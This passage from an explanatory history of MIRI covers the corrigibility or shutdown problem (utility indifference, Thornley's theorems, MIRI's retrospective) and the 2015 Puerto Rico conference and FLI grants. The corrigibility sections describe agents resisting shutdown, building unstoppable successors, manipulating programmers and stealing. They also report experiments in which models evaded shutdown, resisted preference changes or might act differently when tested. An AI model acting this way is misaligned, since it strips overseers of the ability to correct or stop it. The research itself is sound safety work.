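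Soares and colleagues adapted this idea, called utility indifference, to the button by adding a correction term f to the shutdown case:

- If the button is unpressed, U = U_N(a₁, o, a₂).
- If the button is pressed, U = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁).
- f(a₁) = E[U_N | unpressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁].

Here o is what the agent observes after its first action, and E is the expected value given that action and whether the button is pressed. The correction adds the value the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down.

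With the figures above and shutdown worth 0, the correction for the default action is 10 − 0 = 10, so the agent expects a utility of 10 with or without a press. For the action that hinders the press, it expects 9 either way. It therefore chooses the default, and the chance of a press no longer affects that choice. After a press the agent still shuts down, because its second action cannot change the correction and it can only improve U_S.

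Before the observation, the agent therefore behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button. This removes the incentive to sacrifice anything to make a press more or less likely, but it also causes two serious faults.

The agent will not give up any expected utility to keep its successors stoppable. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey the button would reduce the agent's expected score under U_N from 10 points to 9.9, and machines that ignore the button would lower U_S by 1,000. If the agent leaves the safeguard out, the correction rises by 1,000 to cancel the loss, so the agent expects 10 points even if somebody presses the button, compared with 9.9 if it includes the safeguard. It therefore leaves the safeguard out, and would do so however small that reduction or great the danger. *Human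 Control* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in a different formal model. Utility indifference works there only under strong assumptions, including that the agent remains able to obey regardless of its earlier actions. Without that assumption, the agent may build helpers that nobody can shut down.

The agent also has an incentive to arrange for the button to be pressed when things go badly. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it does nothing, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value of U_N given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same amount when the button is pressed, so its expected utility rises from 5 to 10. The arm has no effect on the coin, but the agent acts as if pressing the button on tails prevented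 tails.

This matters more outside a coin game. The agent could take wild gambles and have itself shut down in every case except the best one. If it couldn't press the button itself, it might commit in advance to acting destructively after any disappointing outcome, so that people would press the button. If the programmers tended to shut it down after events that were good news according to U_N, it would have a reason to change the programmers.

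Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixable. The neglect of successors looked harder to fix, because the method depends on compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown. Conditions 4 and 5 are also in tension, since nobody had said how much normal utility an agent should give up to stay stoppable. If the amount were unlimited, the agent would spend all its resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down. Even U_S is hard to write, because an agent in the middle of a construction project could endanger people by giving up control of its machines at once, while dismantling the work safely might take days. The paper concludes that the problem is still "wide open" and that a solution may have to abandon utility maximisation.

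### Attempts at repair

"Corrigibility" suggests replacing conditional probabilities with counterfactual reasoning, an idea readers soon worked out in an online discussion with Soares. With conditional probabilities, the agent considers what it would expect if it learned that the button was unpressed. With the arm in place, that is evidence that the coin landed heads. With a causal intervention, the agent instead imagines that something outside the world sets the button to "unpressed" and leaves the coin alone. The coin still lands heads half the time, so the agent gains nothing by building the arm.

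One version also makes the agent count the value of U_S in an imagined press before any real one, which gives it a reason to keep its successors stoppable. Soares thought that this seemed to meet all five conditions, but he was not confident, and another reader found a flaw. Suppose somebody offers the agent a deal in which it gives up 1 unit of U_N now and gets 2 back if the button counts as unpressed. The agent may accept even when the button has been pressed and it is certain to lose the unit, because it gives weight to an imagined world in which it gets the 2 units. Soares agreed that people could exploit the agent in this way. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered another causal rule, but Arbital reports a suspicion that an agent using it would misbehave because it would ignore real connections between the button and the rest of the world.

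Some learning algorithms already have a limited form of indifference. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that Q-learning, a common method, does not teach an agent to avoid interruptions, because it values each situation by the best action available there, as though the agent will always be free to take it. A related method, Sarsa, learns from the actions the agent really takes, so the agent can learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. A small change to Sarsa corrects this. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls the Q-learning approach ignorance, because the agent in effect disregards the possibility of interruption. These results concern agents that cannot modify themselves, so they do not address the problem of successors.

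### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked how much of the difficulty depends on utility functions. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) proves three theorems about a wider class of agents. The first concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. If its preferences meet six fairly weak conditions, it will try to prevent a press whenever it prefers what follows if the button stays unpressed, and try to cause one whenever it prefers what follows if the button is pressed.

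The second theorem shows that a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference. Suppose an agent discovers facts and can have a short or a long life, with between 0 and 5 discoveries in each. To be useful, it should prefer whichever of two equally long lives has more discoveries. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or values them equally, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the button. The third theorem shows that an agent with any patience will sometimes accept a loss now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the larger the loss it will accept.

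Thornley responded by dropping the requirement that the agent's preferences be complete. People often have incomplete preferences. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when chocolate chips are added to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. In 2025 Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences between lives of the same length but never between lives of different lengths. With some further conditions, this makes an agent neutral, meaning that it never gives up anything it values to change the probability of a longer or shorter life.

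Suppose an agent that wants paperclips can allow or resist shutdown. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of being shut down early with 1 paperclip and a 10% chance of being shut down late with 3. Resisting reverses the probabilities but uses up a paperclip, so the agent ends with 0 if shutdown is early and 2 if it is late. An ordinary maximiser resists, because it expects 1.8 paperclips instead of 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if shutdown is early and 3 instead of 2 if it is late, so it allows shutdown. The main attraction of the proposal is that this works even though the agent's goal is wrong.

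The same neutrality makes the agent reckless. If it can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, it steals, even when theft makes an early shutdown almost certain and will probably cost its user $100 later. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft. He also concedes that a neutral agent might build helpers that resist shutdown, but thinks it could much more easily make copies of itself, which would also be neutral.

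Simple agents that collect coins on a grid have learned this neutrality in experiments. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such an agent gives up too much, because it chooses at random between a short game and a long one even if the long game offers far more coins. Thornley expects that every action open to a real agent will leave some chance of each possible lifespan, so the agent could still make long-term investments. But it would not accept even a small loss to keep running, and a useful machine often should.

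Thorstad also doubts that the theorems show a danger of catastrophe. He says they describe an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog that wants to eat something off the pavement may still drop it when told to, and an AI could treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would do great harm. But this only helps if the AI already cares about the harm or about what people want. Soares and colleagues wanted a method that works even when the programmers have got the AI's goals wrong. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects the goals to be bad enough to cause a catastrophe needs to argue for that claim.

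### MIRI's retrospective

MIRI returned to the subject in the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The passages, which a reader collected in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, describe workshops at which mathematicians, including a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, failed to find a really good solution. MIRI concluded from these failures that corrigibility is "anti-natural" for a highly intelligent system, because solving hard problems means getting around obstacles, and a programmer's attempt at correction is one more obstacle. It expects training for both intelligence and corrigibility to damage at least one of them. MIRI also regrets the name "shutdown problem" and now thinks "preference-learning problem" would have been better, because the question was how an AI can let people keep adjusting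 its preferences without manipulating them or removing the mechanism for adjustment.

One commenter replied that utility indifference, with a known change, already solves the narrow problem of switching goals. Suppose Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. If somebody presses a button, he must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and his pay changes to make up for the difference. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral when it is pressed, he gets an extra £10, so he has no reason to touch the button. Because the payment depends on where he actually is, he also cannot use a press to avoid losing money for a delay, which removes the problem with the coin.

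The reply seems right about the narrow problem, but the commenter points out that Bob would not spend even a second on a route that prepares him for both destinations. For the same reason, such an agent would not devote any resources to keeping its successors stoppable. MIRI's version of the problem requires the AI to install the button in any robots it builds, so condition 4 is still unmet.

Other commenters questioned how much anyone can conclude from the failures. The 2015 paper considers only expected-utility maximisers, a description that does not fit people, animals, companies or language models well. One commenter thought MIRI would need something like twenty papers, each weakening the assumptions in a different way, to justify its confidence. This is a strong objection to treating the paper as evidence that corrigibility is hard in general, though Thornley's theorems have since extended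 part of the result.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares. He thinks an AI with corrigibility as its only goal might help its makers correct its remaining flaws, and so become more corrigible over time. Paul Christiano had earlier argued that corrigibility could reinforce itself in this way. Harms does not know whether this effect is stronger than the incentive to resist correction, and considers the plan too risky to rely on. In an interview recorded in October 2025, he said that almost nobody had tested it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise finds no result that settles the question.

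### Correction in today's models

AI companies now ask for something like corrigibility in ordinary language. In the new constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic asks them not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development, and generally to put this ahead of their other aims, including ethics, when these conflict. Its reason is close to the one Soares and colleagues gave, that a model may have flawed values without knowing it. Critics of corrigibility research have complained that a model is faulted either way, as dangerous if it resists retraining and as easy to corrupt if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* answers that alignment researchers had been asking for almost a decade for models that accept correction.

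The experimental evidence is mixed. Some leading models have got around a shutdown to finish a task, and a Claude model resisted a change to its preferences in a 2024 experiment. Thorstad points out that clear instructions to allow shutdown greatly reduced the resistance in most cases. Thorstad also notes that in a follow-up with three models, the resistance disappeared when researchers explained how or why to shut down. A member of Palisade Research, which ran the original shutdown tests, replied in the discussion of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* that confusion could not explain all of the resistance, because some models still resisted after very explicit instructions. Another participant questioned whether good behaviour in these tests means much, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

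## The Puerto Rico conference, the grants and the new director

Many more people began to worry about superintelligence in 2014, the year MIRI released the corrigibility paper. In mid-2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines much smarter than people. The physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave similar warnings in the press. Bill Gates later said he did not understand why some people were not concerned.

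At first MIRI took little credit for this. In its review of 2014, MIRI wrote that its own outreach had declined that year while public outreach on its main concerns had grown massively, "due mostly to the efforts of others". It named Bostrom, Hawking, Musk and two new organisations, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Boston. A few months later Soares claimed more, telling an online forum that MIRI had "played a pretty big role" in bringing the issue to the world's attention. Both statements can be true if MIRI had influenced the people who later reached the public. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found both new organisations and also gave money to MIRI, but that doesn't show who persuaded whom.

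### The conference and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn paid for it and 79 people took part, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The scientific committee included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the three founders of Google's AI company DeepMind, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Muehlhauser, Soares and Yudkowsky attended from MIRI, as did Katja Grace, who ran its forecasting project, AI Impacts.

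The programme, which FLI published in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), had four themes: the economic effects of AI, the law, how and when people might create human-level AI, and the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky was on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind and Vernor Vinge, the writer after whom MIRI had named Vingean reflection. The session's questions included whether "friendly AI", MIRI's old term, was possible.

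Soares had expected to spend the conference answering people who saw no serious risk, but he wrote in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) that the participants quickly agreed that many challenges lay ahead. FLI admitted no journalists and barred participants from repeating one another's remarks without permission, so the open letter that followed is better evidence of what people were willing to endorse.

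The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called for more research on making AI systems do what people want. About 8,600 people signed it that year, including Hawking, five people from MIRI, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leading researchers on neural networks. The letter does not mention superintelligence or human extinction, only "potential pitfalls", so even someone who rejected MIRI's main argument could have signed it.

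A longer and more specific document with almost the same title, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), accompanied the letter. It begins with short-term questions about jobs, legal liability, autonomous weapons and reliable software. One example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible, when it should be to get the floor clean. If the robot can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

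The document then discusses systems that might surpass people at most mental tasks. Russell and colleagues compared researching the risks of such systems with buying home insurance, which people do even though their house will probably not burn down. They did not argue that the systems were likely to arrive soon. The open problems they listed include the Löbian obstacle to trust between formal reasoners.

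MIRI had prepared its technical agenda with the conference in mind, and Soares noted that the priorities document cited the agenda extensively. FLI also published *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which thanks Soares and MIRI for the agenda and has a section on corrigibility.

### The grants

Soon after the conference, Musk promised FLI $10 million for research. Revathi Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". FLI planned to award about $6 million in a first round. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, reported about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. FLI invited roughly the best quarter of applicants to submit full proposals and announced 37 winners on 1 July.

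Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 because it thought that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers, had helped review the applications. The extra money also made it easier to fund shorter projects. FLI had to spend Musk's money evenly over three years, so funding such projects could leave part of the budget unused. About eight of the 37 winners had been below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute.

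FLI's figures for the total differ. Its annual report gives $7.1 million, close to the sum of Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's contribution, while its page on the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. The individual awards in the annual report add up to $6,704,830. These are some of them:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | $1,500,000 | Research centre on AI strategy and policy, with Cambridge |
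| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | $342,727 | Aligning AI with human values |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | $250,000 | MIRI's technical agenda |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | $227,212 | Learning what people want from imperfect choices |
| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | $200,000 | AI that explains its decisions |
| Bas Steunebrink, IDSIA | $196,650 | Testing self-improving AI through experience |
| Heather Roff, Denver | $136,918 | Human control of autonomous weapons |
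| Michael Webb, Stanford | $76,318 | Economic effects of AI |
| Katja Grace, MIRI | $49,310 | AI Impacts |
| Ramana Kumar, Cambridge | $36,750 | Self-reference in formal proofs |

MIRI received or administered three of these awards, which totaled $336,060, about 5% of the money awarded. The $250,000 award was to pay for workshops and a few person-years of research over three years, according to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015). The award to AI Impacts supported its forecasting work, which included comparing the computing power of the brain with that of supercomputers. MIRI administered Kumar's award, which was for the work with Fallenstein on trust between formal reasoners. Jessica Taylor, whom MIRI had just hired, was to work with Evans. If his award is included, MIRI's researchers were involved in projects that received about 8% of the money.

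Most of the other winners were at universities, and their projects included finding out when a neural network is likely to be wrong, verifying software and writing a code of ethics for AI researchers. FLI also funded a direct alternative to MIRI's approach. Steunebrink's group at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, argued that proofs about self-improving machines depend on unrealistic assumptions and are limited by Löb's theorem. The group proposed machines that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep the ones that work well in practice.

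Open Philanthropy thought the selection panel had chosen well but regretted that few projects concerned deep learning, the training of large neural networks. FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, perhaps partly for that reason. The shortage of deep learning projects looks more serious now, since deep learning produced today's strongest AI systems.

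### From Muehlhauser to Soares

On 6 May 2015 Muehlhauser announced that he was leaving to do research at GiveWell. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, he explained that he had been reluctant to give up a research post when the board asked him to run MIRI in 2011. He was still enthusiastic about MIRI's work and promised to keep advising it and donating to it. GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures had created Open Philanthropy, where Muehlhauser worked first as a research analyst and later as the head of its grantmaking on AI governance and policy.

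Soares became executive director on 1 June with the board's unanimous support. He had been working at Google when he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, and MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards. In little more than a year as a researcher he wrote a dozen papers, half as the main author. He had co-founded "a startup or two" and managed volunteer theatres, but he wrote in *Introductions* that the directorship was his first professional leadership role.

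With the appointment, MIRI lost one of its few full-time researchers. This was a serious loss because Muehlhauser considered researchers harder to find than managers, although Soares thought that recruiting more researchers was now one of the director's main tasks.

On 11 June Soares answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Asked what would change, he said that MIRI would probably have "more engagement with the academic mainstream". He added that Muehlhauser, his predecessor, might well have done the same after enlarging the research team, and that he himself had opportunities Muehlhauser had lacked a year earlier. Soares also mentioned lessons Muehlhauser had passed on from MIRI's past mistakes, including working on the biggest constraint first and relying less on one's own theories than on advice from people who had done something similar.

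MIRI made some progress in academia that year. It helped to organise a conference on decision theory at Cambridge University, and Russell and Selman became its research advisers. It also wanted to publish in more prestigious places. A year later, Bourgon judged the results as moderate but not great.

### Hiring and fundraising

Soares said in June that MIRI lacked researchers more than money. MIRI had concluded from the conference in January that funding for the field was about to improve, and had begun preparing to grow. That summer it held six workshops to introduce people to its research problems. It also sponsored a three-week fellows programme, run with the Center for Applied Rationality, to prepare mathematicians and computer scientists for alignment research.

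MIRI hired four research fellows in 2015: Patrick LaVictoire in March, Taylor in August, Andrew Critch in September and Scott Garrabrant in December. Soares had stopped doing research, so these hires brought the research team from three to six. MIRI also began paying its research associates, who worked on its problems from other institutions and had mostly been unpaid.

According to Bourgon, the summer events led directly to job offers for two people, Garrabrant and Mihaly Barasz. MIRI already knew both. Barasz had been one of the four participants in the 2012 trial workshop, and Garrabrant had visited MIRI in 2014. The events may have helped MIRI decide whom to hire, but these two offers don't show that MIRI found new talent through them.

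MIRI also changed how it raised money. In earlier summers, large donors had promised to match other donations. GiveWell and the writer Ben Kuhn doubted that this worked, and MIRI acknowledged that most of its large donors would have given anyway. In 2015 MIRI instead set five targets, from $250,000 to $6 million, and described what it would do at each level. Soares (2015) reported that 263 donors gave about $632,000, more than in any earlier MIRI fundraiser. This passed the second target, $500,000, at which MIRI had planned to expand to ten core researchers over the following year. In early 2016 MIRI slowed its hiring to train its recent hires.

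Contributions for the whole year rose by 28%, from $1,237,557 in 2014 to $1,584,109 in 2015, even though the investor Peter Thiel stopped supporting MIRI that year. His foundation had given about $250,000 in 2014, including matching funds, or a fifth of that year's contributions. New sources more than made up for the loss. An anonymous donor gave $219,000, MIRI received $166,943 from its FLI grants, and at least $137,023 came through Raising for Effective Giving, a fundraising group, and a related foundation. These sums made up about a third of the 2015 total, but the largest was a single gift and the FLI grants would end after three years.

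### The birthplace of the field?

In July 2015 Soares predicted that some people would one day regard the meeting in Puerto Rico as the "birthplace" of AI alignment as a field. By his count, fewer than five people had been working on alignment full-time a year earlier.

The conference led to the open letter and to Musk's donation, and so to the first grant programme aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy later reported that by early 2017 the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and that the winners had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The open letter also prompted an official at the National Science Foundation, a major American funder of research, to contact Russell. One of the foundation's calls for proposals then included language similar to FLI's. CSER (2017) called the conference a "landmark" when FLI held a sequel at Asilomar in California.

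But work in the field began before the conference. The open letter mentions a panel on the long-term future of AI that AAAI had set up in 2008. Horvitz and Selman, who chaired that panel, were also on the committee for Puerto Rico. MIRI had been holding research workshops since 2012, and its agenda was ready before the conference began. FLI's annual report lists AAAI's first workshop on AI and ethics among the results of the conference, the letters and the grants. But that workshop, where Soares presented the corrigibility paper, took place later in the same month as the conference, so its organisers must have planned it beforehand.

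The grants also produced less new work than the number of papers suggests. Open Philanthropy judged that eight of the 37 grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism community who would probably have done something similar anyway. It had also become more worried that some researchers were applying the label "safety research" to work they already planned to do. It thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow and nine others were good enough that it might have funded them itself.

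The conference can be seen as the point when a very small field gained money and academic respectability, but it did much less for the kind of research MIRI wanted. Soares said in June 2015 that he knew of nobody outside MIRI working towards a theory of highly reliable advanced agents. He was also unsure whether the wider interest would last. His expectations for the next five years ranged from "that was a nice fad while it lasted" to billions of dollars for the field. He warned donors that researchers might spend the new money entirely on short-term problems such as the safety of drones and driverless cars.
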